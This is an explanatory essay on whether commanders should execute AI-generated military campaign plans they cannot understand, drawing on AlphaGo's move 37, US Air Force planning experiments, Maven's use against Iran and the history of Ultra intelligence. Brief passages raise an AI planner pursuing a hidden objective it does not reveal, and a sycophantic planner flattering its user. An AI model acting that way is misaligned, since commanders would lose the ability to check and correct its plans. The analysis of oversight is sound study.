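# Carrying Out Military Plans That Human Commanders Cannot Understand or Audit

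## What does it mean to carry out a plan that nobody on the staff can explain?

A military plan is opaque when the staff can read its orders but cannot work out the reasons for them. Human planners seldom produce such plans, since whoever wrote the plan can usually explain it. But an AI system might propose a way of fighting that works for reasons no officer at the headquarters can follow, and a commander would then have to decide whether to carry it out.

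A campaign plan links a series of operations, over weeks or months, to a war aim. The commander relies on a staff to prepare it. The staff are the officers at a headquarters who gather intelligence, keep track of friendly forces, propose what to do and turn decisions into orders. Each proposal, called a course of action, is one possible way to carry out a mission, and the commander accepts, changes or rejects it. An AI planner is an AI system that generates courses of action or whole campaign plans. In the United States, the large regional and functional headquarters and the joint commands under them do campaign planning. The U.S. Army War College's *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026) covers planning at these levels.

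In an invented case, the strait plan, an enemy has blocked a strait and a commander has orders to reopen it. An AI planner proposes a 60-day campaign in which the force gives up an island airfield on day 12. The staff considers the airfield essential, and nobody on the staff can say what giving it up gains. The planner forecasts a 70 percent chance of success. The staff estimates a 50 percent chance for its own plan, which holds the airfield.

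### How a staff tests a plan

Teaching material from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy describes American joint planning as logical steps: examine the mission, develop several courses of action, analyse and compare them, select the best, and write the plan or order. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists five tests for a course of action. It should be feasible with the available time, space and resources; acceptable, meaning that the expected gain justifies the losses; suitable, meaning that it accomplishes the task and its purpose; distinguishable from the alternatives; and complete. The staff then plays the plan out in a war game against the enemy's likely responses. Planners also mark decision points, the times or places at which the commander expects to choose between options. For these they may prepare a branch, which is an alternative for the current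 operation if events depart from the main plan, or a sequel, which is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends.

Much of the testing of a plan happens in conversation. A commander might ask why the landing is on the north shore, and an officer might answer that the enemy has only two submarines and keeps both in the south. Together, such reasons form the plan's rationale, the grounds for expecting its steps to produce its result. The commander can check each reason separately, for example by having intelligence officers look for submarines. The commander also knows when the plan would stop making sense, in this case if a third submarine appeared in the north. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine accordingly has planners pass on the rationale for key decisions to the people who will execute the plan.

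The staff can apply only some of the five tests to the strait plan. They can see that it differs from the alternative and covers every task, and they can partly check whether it is feasible by counting fuel, ships and days. But they cannot judge whether the plan serves its purpose or justifies giving up the airfield, because they do not know what the withdrawal is for. The commander could approve it anyway. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, doctrine is official advice and the commander's judgment is paramount in all situations.

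### Orders, reasons and what should happen next

A staff can know three separate things about a plan: its orders, its rationale, and what the staff should observe if the plan is working. When a plan is opaque, the staff is missing only the rationale.

The orders have to be clear enough for people to carry out. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War*, an account of a conference at the U.S. Army War College, says that orders to soldiers must stay as simple as "go here, dig in, shoot that" even when no one can understand the overall plan. An AI planner can also supply the observations without explaining anything. A stated forecast is the planner's prediction, recorded before the plan begins, of what the force will observe and when. The strait plan might include a forecast that the enemy will have moved anti-ship missiles onto the abandoned island by day 20. An officer with no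 idea why that would help can still check on day 20 whether it has happened. The 70 percent figure is much harder to check, since the campaign will end only once and either outcome is compatible with it.

A secret plan differs from an unexplainable one because somebody knows the reasons for it and withholds them, so a commander with the right clearance can get them. A complicated plan has too many reasons for one reader, but a group can divide them up. A rail timetable for moving an army may be too much for any single officer to check, yet ten officers could check every line in a week. The boundary between complicated and unexplainable plans is blurred, because the reasons for a plan can all be written down and still be too long for anyone to read. One expert told the War College conference that an AI system could print a proof that its solution was the best one, given its inputs, but that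 the proof would be a search tree too big for any human to look through.

Other decisions are too fast to follow. Crews can switch the Aegis air-defence system to automatic when there are too many incoming missiles for them to handle, and it will fire its interceptors unaided. Engineers wrote the rules Aegis follows, so they can review its choices afterwards. The strait plan runs for two months, so the staff would have plenty of time to study an explanation if there were one.

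### Move 37

Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* (2024), uses the board game Go as a model for this situation. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players normally avoid pressing a stone from that far out because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the edge.

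The professionals thought something had gone wrong. A textbook chapter from Manning recounts that Michael Redmond, who was commentating, did a double-take on air and briefly took the stone off his demonstration board. The next day he still did not really understand how the move worked. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before he replied. In a documentary that Simpson quotes, Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, said his first reaction was that humans never play this move because it is bad, and "we don't know why; it's just bad." So the experts' objection had no stated reason either, and rested on what generations of players had found to work.

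AlphaGo won the game. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that a hundred or so moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Most people remember that version, but accounts from the time were less clear-cut. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's estimates had made it the likely winner from midway, while the commentators could not tell who was ahead. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk attributed the defeat to mistakes that Lee made later, when short of time. KataGo, a later Go program, provides better evidence that the move was sound. According to the analysis in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played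 the same move.

After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Google reported that, on AlphaGo's data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (Scharre, 2023) traces the estimate to AlphaGo's database of 30 million moves by human experts. The number matters for the military case, but people often misread it. It measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was. Lee's move 78 in game four, which AlphaGo lost, had the same odds.

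In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) reports Hassabis's explanation that the program maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the size of the win. Simpson gives the example of a choice between an 89 percent chance of a substantial victory and a 90 percent chance of a marginal one, where AlphaGo takes the 90. People like a big lead, partly because they enjoy it and partly because it is a rough guide to who will win. When the size of the lead is a poor guide, the program's best move can look like a blunder.

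In Go the margin of victory hardly matters, because all wins count the same. Simpson notes that outside a game the choice of what to optimise has large consequences. If a commander values a narrow victory half as much as a substantial one, an 89 percent chance of a substantial victory is worth 0.89, and a 90 percent chance of a narrow one only 0.45. If the staff asked its AI planner only to maximise the chance that the strait is open on day 60, the planner would give no weight to whether the force still has an airfield on day 61. The withdrawal on day 12 might be brilliant, or it might serve an objective that the staff specified badly.

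### Simpson's argument

Simpson gives the quality that move 37 displayed the name "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI planners to display it too. His argument has five steps:

1. AI planners will sometimes recommend courses of action that no human commander would choose and that look wasteful or dangerous.
2. The greatest advantage of having an AI planner lies in just these recommendations, because they can exploit the enemy's errors and throw it off balance.
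3. Such a recommendation runs against the accepted principles of military decision-making, which are what a commander would use to judge it. The commander therefore cannot judge it on its own merits.
4. All that remains to go on is how reliable the system is in general.
5. Establishing that reliability is the job of the institutions that develop, test and authorise the system, so responsibility for the result moves from the commander towards them.

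He even thinks commanders have a duty to follow the AI planner's recommendations once their military knows that these give better results at less risk, because commanders may not give up a better outcome for the comfort of an explanation.

The support for the first two steps comes mostly from games. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line, which according to a Go proverb leads only to defeat. Baker and Fan write that most players would have rejected the idea instantly, but AlphaGo slowly turned it into a winning advantage. Scharre collects similar cases from poker and chess, but also reports that such programs can be brittle. OpenAI's engineers had to rework their system for the video game Dota 2 every time the developer updated the game, and war doesn't even have fixed rules between updates. The examples are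 also a biased sample, because people remember the strange moves that won. Most courses of action that look terrible to a competent staff presumably are terrible. How close armed forces have come to relying on AI campaign plans is also relevant to the first step. Whether commanders gain by acting on what they cannot check is partly a historical question. In the Second World War, some acted on Ultra, intelligence from deciphered enemy messages, without knowing its source, and some took scientists' advice against their own experience.

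If Simpson is right about where the advantage lies, refusing every plan that the staff cannot follow also carries a risk. Breaking Defense concludes that an opponent who trusts his AI would be likely to outmanoeuvre a force that did so. One participant at the War College asked at what point an officer gives up trying to understand and hits "the I-believe button".

The argument depends most on its third step, which is also the most open to attack. That step fails if someone can make an AI planner explain its plan, or if a staff can find errors in a plan without understanding all of it. It is also incomplete, because a reliable planner might still be pursuing a hidden objective, a goal that differs from the one it was given and that it does not reveal. Whether a staff could detect such an objective is a separate problem. Simpson considers the moment of approval, but a campaign goes on for weeks,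 and the commander of the strait plan can compare stated forecasts with events every morning. That comparison is useful only if there is a way to tell a plan that looks like a failure from one that is failing, and a rule for when to stop. The force must also still be able to plan without the AI, or it will have no alternative when it stops.

For the fourth step, let *q* be the commander's confidence that the planner's 70 percent estimate for the strait plan is right. Suppose that if the estimate is wrong, the force, now without its airfield, has a 20 percent chance of success. The overall chance of success is then 0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*), which beats the staff's 50 percent only if *q* is above 0.6. If a mistaken plan would still leave a 40 percent chance, *q* need only be above one third. So the commander needs to estimate *q* and know roughly how bad the plan would be if the planner were wrong.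 The natural source for *q* is the planner's track record, though Simpson concedes that no training exercise includes the real enemy. How long that record would have to be when wars are rare is a statistical question. Financial firms face a version of it because some of them run trading strategies that nobody can explain, and their supervisors have had to decide what to demand in place of an explanation.

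The law of war bears on the fifth step because it places duties on the people who plan and decide on attacks. Simpson's moral claim about blame does not settle whether a commander may lawfully order an attack for reasons that nobody can give.

### Who carries the risk

A surprising plan also moves danger from some soldiers to others. Simpson's example is an AI system that sends a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry. Tanks in streets are vulnerable to enemy infantry, so by ordinary military judgment the plan puts the tank crew in more danger and the soldiers who would have gone on foot in less. The plan may reduce the total risk. But Simpson thinks that when a plan falls outside the range human commanders would choose, some troops will almost inevitably carry more risk so that others can carry less, and those troops may never find out.

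The strait plan is probably safer for the troops who would have defended the island, but probably not for the crews of ships that counted on aircraft from the airfield. Soldiers accept danger in general when they join up, and they cannot veto particular orders afterwards. Simpson argues that in return their superiors must take care to expose them to no more danger than the campaign needs. Under the staff's plan, a commander could tell those crews what their risk was meant to achieve, but under the strait plan the commander could point only to the planner's record and its forecast. The end of the campaign would not settle whether the exchange was fair, because the force can carry out only one of the plans and nobody will see how the other would have gone.

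## How close are armed forces to relying on AI campaign plans?

There is no public record of an armed force carrying out an opaque campaign plan. Armed forces have used AI planners in exercises and, in 2026, in a war. Most published results concern short tactical plans, such as which aircraft should strike which target and with what weapon, and officers could follow the reasoning. Secret programmes may have gone further. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a design study from South Korea, notes that secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature any country's system is.

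### The Air Force experiments

The most complete public figures come from the US Air Force, which ran three experiments in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers had two weeks to build a planning tool and try it with military personnel.

DASH-2, held in the summer, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this without help, then built software for the task. The official account, Deb Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made each recommendation in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

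Days later Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, was more guarded. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he told reporters that the software had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the human staff had generated three in 16 minutes. But he said that not all of the software's plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example, in which the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors like this take more expertise to correct than blatant ones.

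Both accounts can be true, because software as accurate as humans still makes many mistakes if the humans do. Henley also says that in one case, changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. If only 70 percent of the options from one of the two most prolific tools had been valid, about 90 of the 300 it produced for each problem would have been invalid, and an officer would have had three minutes to find them before the next problem.

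In September, DASH-3 brought in American, Canadian and British personnel and set harder problems, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes. The Air Force rated 97 percent of the best tool's options "viable and tactically valid", compared with only 48 percent of the humans'.

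Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, explained some of that gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The company with the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand so that its software could process them. The humans had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material and work under deliberate time pressure on problems outside their normal training. One planner was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund also said that no tool was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

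The comparison also calls for caution because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. It doesn't show that the tools had stopped making the mistakes seen in DASH-2, since the simulation did not fully include weather and people added the effects of weather by hand. A valid plan may also still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part and came to trust the tools, described some of their output as "about 80% solutions".

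### What the judges could recognise

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) explains "viable and tactically valid" as essentially whether a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces, which officers know how to check. The score therefore measures how often a tool produces plans that a competent officer would accept, and a plan can't score higher for merits the officer doesn't see. If a DASH tool had proposed the equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37, the evaluators would probably have counted it among the 3 percent of failures, along with any plan that used infrared weapons under cloud. Developers who then adjusted the tool to raise its score would have removed its best ideas as well as its worst.

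Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to limit AI, at least at first, to narrow uses whose results people can judge. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that operators still have a good intuition of what those results should look like. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it gives the commander of the strait plan no data on how often an AI planner is right when the staff thinks it is wrong.

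The Army Research Laboratory tested COA-GPT, a planner built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, by using a computer game's score instead of judges to rate its plans. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had the system plan an attack across a river in a modified version of StarCraft II, and ran 50 simulations for each version of the system. The best version, which received human feedback, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the expert, perhaps because each of its units kept to its first order for the whole battle, while the expert could redirect units throughout.

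Even this score had human judgment built into it. A plan earned ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit it destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost and each retreat back over a bridge. A plan that won by first giving up ground, as the strait plan is supposed to, would have lost points for the retreat. The enemy was a script that held fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol, so there was no opposing commander to disorient.

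COA-GPT was also unlikely to produce very strange plans. Its instructions contained extracts from Army doctrine and required it to justify each plan by four of the five tests that staffs already use. COA-GPT is still experimental. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes a trial in July 2026 during a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California.

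After a later DASH experiment, Ohlund told Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the Air Force series was turning to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Evaluators will find it harder to score answers to those problems as a percentage.

### From strikes to campaigns

The Pentagon also wants to use AI in campaign planning. DefenseScoop (March 2025) reported that Thunderforge, a prototype planning system, would go first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, where its tasks would include campaign development. By June the Indo-Pacific command was about to use it in an annual tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

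Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026 with its Pacific, Southern and European commands, has a wider remit. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes it as running "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. (The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office in November and kept its programmes, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).) The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, is mostly about kill chain execution. AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, but they do not select or strike targets autonomously. Neither description shows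 that a commander has used a campaign plan written by Agent Network.

The most detailed account of AI in real campaign planning comes from a sceptic, Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how he and his colleagues used language models while planning the transformation of their command. They worked largely with Anthropic's Claude inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's data and planning system. When they applied the models to the command's roles and missions, every answer was orderly and defensible, but each failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above another. Seeing where the answers failed helped the planners reach their final recommendation, which was that the commander keep three separate roles and accept the inconsistency.

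Denzel concludes that AI makes adequate plans easy to produce without improving the theory behind a campaign. He argues that a campaign depends on what the commander thinks matters most and which risks the commander accepts, and that better data and prompts can't supply those priorities. This is convincing about aims, since only a commander or a government can decide how much it matters to have an airfield on day 61. The argument is less convincing about how to achieve those aims. Once the aim is set, whether giving up the airfield helps to open the strait has a correct answer, even if nobody on the staff knows it, and a good enough AI planner might get it right more often than the staff does.

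Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, are sceptical on more practical grounds. In experiments at the U.S. Army War College, language models could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography, or remember material beyond the amount of text they could process at once, all of which a 60-day campaign requires. In a war game there in July 2025, a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, for an early recommendation. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources, which the players took half an hour to notice. Even then, one of them deferred to it because "the machine said it was okay."

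Given such failings, Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that commanders will soon execute valid strategies they cannot comprehend, a prospect Hill and Blair raised in *Alien Oracles* (2025). Wilcox and Metcalf call their own evidence anecdotal, and their evidence about capabilities is already dated because much stronger models have replaced GPT-4o. The player's deference is still relevant, because a better model would be right more often and people would probably defer to it more.

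### Maven in the war on Iran

Maven's most prominent public use was in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that it also identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated a course of action for the strike, including the direction of attack and the munitions. With Claude built in, Maven could list targets by type, rank them by importance, and draw up new lists from damage reports within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic as a supplier.

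The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a pace of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven also reduces the number of people needed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an earlier Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

The courses of action Klare described were for individual strikes. An officer with enough time could see why a particular unit should hit a particular missile battery with a particular bomb, but the process left little time. An analysis from RUSI, a British defence institute, argues that in the strike on a school at Minab, cutting targeting to seconds removed the time in which someone would have had to check how old the data were. So people may not examine even a plan they are able to understand.

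Some reports made Maven sound more like a campaign planner. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Washington Post's description of it as "turning weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations". But someone must decide what the strikes are for before targets can be ranked by importance. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* called the air campaign tactically impressive even as the war dragged on and the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed, and its later post-mortem asks whether the war's strategic design was sound. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for adopting such technology for speed, "strategic aims notwithstanding". Critics can reasonably say that the United States mistook fast targeting for strategy. But nothing on the public record suggests that an AI planner designed the campaign, so that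 would be a human mistake, and the war is poor evidence on whether an AI could design one.

### Chinese views of the black box

China has a particular reason to want AI planners, since its armed forces have little recent combat experience. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), they use AI war games and algorithm-driven war planning as a substitute. Yet Chinese military writers are openly wary of systems they cannot explain. *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (The Star, 2025) describes an article in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, that favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". The article called for commanders to make the final decisions, as a safeguard against errors from AI's "black-box nature". A force that followed this advice would never carry out the strait plan. The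 article also complained that AI's responses often lack originality.

*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the National Bureau of Asian Research, reports that researchers in the Chinese military regard AI command and control as the next step but a distant one, and that the obstacles include unreliable systems and a lack of trustworthy data. According to the South China Morning Post, PLA Daily has also described sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to cater to their users' preferences even when the users are wrong, as a "severe threat". Unlike an opaque planner, a sycophantic one would be dangerous because its plans would seem so reasonable to the commander who asked for them.

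The PLA may not follow the newspaper's recommendations in a war. An author in War on the Rocks who studied more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles argues that Xi Jinping, who has purged much of the high command, hopes AI will compensate for commanders whose competence he does not fully trust. A leader who thinks that way might approve an AI-generated plan over his generals' objections.

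## How did commanders act on Ultra intelligence whose source was hidden from them?

The Allies produced Ultra by intercepting and deciphering the enemy's more important radio messages, including those the Germans enciphered on Enigma machines. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) dates Ultra's contribution from the spring of 1941. The Allies hid the source even from most of their own side, because the Germans would have changed their ciphers if they had learned that the Allies were reading their messages.

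### Who knew what

At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, a section called Hut 6 deciphered German army and air force messages. Hut 3 translated and assessed them and wrote signals to commanders abroad. Special Liaison Units, small detachments at headquarters in the field, deciphered the signals, delivered them by hand and made sure nobody kept them.

The most senior commanders usually knew where the intelligence came from. The US War Department (1943) adopted British rules that normally limited Ultra to the commanders of armies and air forces and a few of their senior staff. The War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), written for the Pacific and Asia, required each of these officers to learn the nature of the source and sign an undertaking before seeing any of the intelligence.

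Those below the commanders cleared to receive Ultra got either disguised intelligence or orders without an explanation. The 1943 rules prohibited orders based on Ultra from containing the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation. Pilots could be told only details that a reconnaissance flight might have discovered. Reconnaissance also had to take place before an attack on a particular target, so that the Germans would have another explanation for the attack.

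A US Army synthesis of wartime experience, now in the records of the National Security Agency, describes how commanders acted on Ultra while its source stayed hidden. Early one morning a signal reported a large concentration of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The air command sent a reconnaissance pilot to look at an area that included the woods, the pilot reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers claimed more than 400 of them by evening. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the German armies in the west. The US 9th Air Force destroyed both within hours and bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover. Some of those aircrews could not be told that they were risking their lives to hide the source.

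### Decrypts disguised as agents' reports

In the early years Bletchley sometimes presented decrypts as the work of spies. Lenihan (2016), in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, found reports from 1941 with phrases such as "Source saw an urgent telegram". According to Deutsch's *The Historical Impact of Revealing The Ultra Secret*, Churchill called the material "Boniface" so that German intelligence would think of a super-agent if they came across the name.

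Disguising decrypts as reports from a spy hid the best reason for believing them, which was that they were the enemy's own messages. The disguise also hid the ways a decrypt can mislead, since a genuine message may be late, incomplete or superseded by a new order. A commander who believed in the spy would have worried instead about whether the spy was lying, had misheard or was working for the other side.

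It is harder to establish how much damage the disguise did. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, follows the British historian Antony Beevor in saying that the commander on Crete thought his information came from an agent, and concludes that he therefore did not fully trust it. But New Zealand Geographic's *Operation Mercury* says that field commanders had instructions to treat Ultra as absolutely reliable, whatever they believed about its origin. Commanders also had other reasons to distrust it. Lenihan quotes an official history which says that Hut 3's first signals to the Middle East were patchy and did not separate the content of a message from Hut 3's inferences. Ralph Bennett, who wrote some of the signals to Crete, thought that commanders distrusted Ultra because they had never before had intelligence that good.

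### The representatives

By 1944 the Americans had a better arrangement. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, ordered that each American field command receiving Ultra in Europe have at least one officer trained to interpret it. About 28 of these "representatives" served. Only two were regular soldiers, and most of the others had been lawyers.

The representatives trained in Hut 3, where they learned its methods and conventions and what it could and could not do. In the field, most also studied other intelligence, such as prisoner interrogations and air photographs, and briefed the commander and other cleared officers for 15 to 30 minutes each morning. They worked under the command's intelligence chief but were only on loan to the command. According to the NSA synthesis, this arrangement helped them enforce the rules on officers who outranked them, and they valued it most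 where the regular intelligence staff was incompetent.

Some Ultra representatives had to put on a "show" at first to keep their audience interested. When the US 9th Army had orders to capture Brest, its representative used Ultra to advise that estimates of the German garrison from other sources were 50 percent too low. A count of prisoners proved him right within a week. This won his commander's trust, and after that Ultra "always had a receptive audience".

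Other representatives had more trouble. Jealous colleagues obstructed the newcomer where the intelligence chief had not stopped rumours about him. Some commands gave their representative so many other duties that he had too little time for Ultra. Even with daily reminders, commanders sometimes wanted to act on a message without arranging cover.

The representatives mostly used Ultra to correct other intelligence. During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said his unit flew from near the town of Essay. An intelligence officer without access to Ultra knew of an airfield at Lessay, but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay at once. The representative remembered one decrypt showing that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay, and another placing fighters at Essay and nearby Lonrai. Reconnaissance aircraft photographed both fields and found a third, at Barville, that no decrypt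 had yet mentioned. Aircraft attacked all three the next day.

The synthesis gives ten such instances as typical, and all ten are successes. It draws mainly on the representatives' accounts of their own work, so it probably makes them look better than they were. But the representatives were also frank about what could go wrong. One warned that it was easy to lose touch with other sources and to assume that Ultra would supply everything. Hut 3 also put map references into its signals without saying whether they came from the German text or from an adviser's guess, so a representative could not tell whether to accept a reference or check it.

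### Crete, May 1941

Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded about 42,000 Allied troops on Crete, had no such officer. German paratroops and glider troops landed on 20 May 1941 and suffered more than 1,800 casualties that day. That night, a New Zealand battalion withdrew from the hill above Maleme airfield, wrongly believing that the Germans had overrun two of its companies. Transport aircraft began landing German reinforcements at the airfield the next day, and by 1 June the Allies had lost the island.

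Freyberg had received the outline of the German plan two weeks earlier. A signal of 6 May listed parachute landings at Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo, followed by more troops by air and then by sea. On 13 May Bletchley sent a longer summary, disguised as a set of German documents that the secret service had obtained in Athens. Lenihan compared both with what happened and found the first, which stayed close to the decrypt, more accurate. Much of the second was educated guesswork, but nobody had marked it as such. It forecast 10,000 men arriving by sea in about a dozen ships. In fact two battalions set out in small motorized sailing vessels, and the Royal Navy destroyed one flotilla and scattered the other.

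Beevor blames Freyberg for misreading Ultra and worrying too much about an attack from the sea. In particular, he cites a signal of 21 May that listed an air landing to attack Canea, the main town near Maleme, and a separate landing from small ships. Beevor argues that Freyberg took this to mean a seaborne attack near Canea was imminent, and so delayed the counter-attack that might have retaken the airfield. Geoffrey Cox, who served on Freyberg's staff, later conceded that Beevor was probably right about the misreading but denied that it mattered, because the signal gave Freyberg no reason to change the counter-attack plan.

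Freyberg's son Paul defended him in a letter to The Spectator, *The truth about Crete* (1991). He wrote that General Wavell, the commander-in-chief in the Middle East, had told his father about Ultra on 30 April and forbidden him to act on it without confirmation from another source. Freyberg knew that too many of his troops were on the beaches, and on 12 May he sent word that Crete could not be held unless the rule changed. Wavell refused, replying that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than put Ultra at risk.

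Freyberg's son is probably right that his father knew the source. The son had a letter from Wavell that confirmed the briefing, and Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, also accepts that it took place. His evidence for the refusal was largely what Freyberg told him shortly before dying in 1963. Lenihan finds this account persuasive because the official inquiry into the battle mentioned another plan for defending Maleme that was never carried out. But Bennett found no evidence that the British commander in Greece had been under any such ban a month earlier. On 16 May Freyberg circulated a report that Bennett thought alarmingly close to the text of the disguised summary. According to Stubbs, Freyberg also signalled Wavell that day that he trusted Crete would be held with the navy's help, which would be surprising if he had just learned that he would lose.

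The son's account has another problem. Lenihan shows that earlier commanders on Crete had identified the same airfields as likely targets before any decrypt mentioned the island, so Freyberg could have given a reason for moving more troops to Maleme that did not reveal Ultra. Stubbs reports that Freyberg did order stronger defences at the airfield on 3 May, but that little changed before the attack, and fewer than a tenth of the New Zealanders were defending it.

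Ian McGibbon, general editor of war history at New Zealand's Ministry for Culture and Heritage, thinks the attention to Ultra is misplaced. In NZHistory's *The Controversies* he accepts that Freyberg made serious tactical errors, but calls the Ultra argument "too simplistic" as an explanation for the failed counter-attack. Only two battalions took part, the Germans had received fresh troops the day before, and the attack might have failed even if it had started on time. He also describes mistakes by officers around Maleme, including two battalion commanders who did not counter-attack when the Germans gained a foothold on the airfield, although they had orders to do so.

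McGibbon's view fits the evidence best. Once the fighting began, a shortage of information hampered Freyberg more than distrust of it did. On the first night, he received no decrypts about the German losses or the German decision to gamble everything on Maleme. A signal the next day reported that the Germans believed the airfield was usable, but it was marked "General Freyberg not informed". Meanwhile, an Australian unit on the island was intercepting uncoded German reports of the fighting, but Freyberg's small intelligence staff was not trained to interpret them. Later in the war, he chose specialist intelligence officers for himself.

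### When a true message misled

General Erwin Rommel arrived in North Africa in early 1941 with orders to wait until May before attacking. Wavell knew of the orders through Ultra. Rommel ignored them and attacked in March, and by the middle of April he had reached the Egyptian frontier. The decrypt was accurate, but the British had treated his orders as a forecast of what he would do. Deutsch adds that the British had to wonder whether the Germans had discovered Ultra and were using it to deceive them.

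The decrypts could have warned Wavell that Rommel would disobey only if someone had said so on a radio link that Bletchley could read. Hinsley notes that Bletchley was then reading the German air force's Enigma traffic but not the army's. Three years later, after the August 1944 landings in southern France, the commander of the US Seventh Army had to decide whether he could chase the retreating Germans without exposing his flank to an attack from the Alps. Ultra contained no sign of one, so he went ahead, and he was right. By then Bletchley was reading far more German traffic, so the absence of a warning was better evidence. A commander who doesn't know how much of the traffic is readable cannot judge how far to rely on the absence of a warning.

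Knowing the source did not guarantee that commanders used it well, either. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided the defeat at Arnhem and the surprise in the Ardennes, both in late 1944, if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

### How far the comparison holds

Ultra reports came from a hidden source, but their content was easy to understand. A cleared officer who read that there were vehicles in a wood could send an aircraft to look, and still had to decide what to do about them. An opaque AI plan already includes that decision, and no photograph could show whether it was right to give up the airfield in the strait plan. Wartime operations research, in which scientists advised commanders to change their methods, is a closer precedent in this respect.

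The soldiers who received orders without explanation were more like the commander in the strait plan, except that someone at a higher headquarters knew the reasons for their orders.

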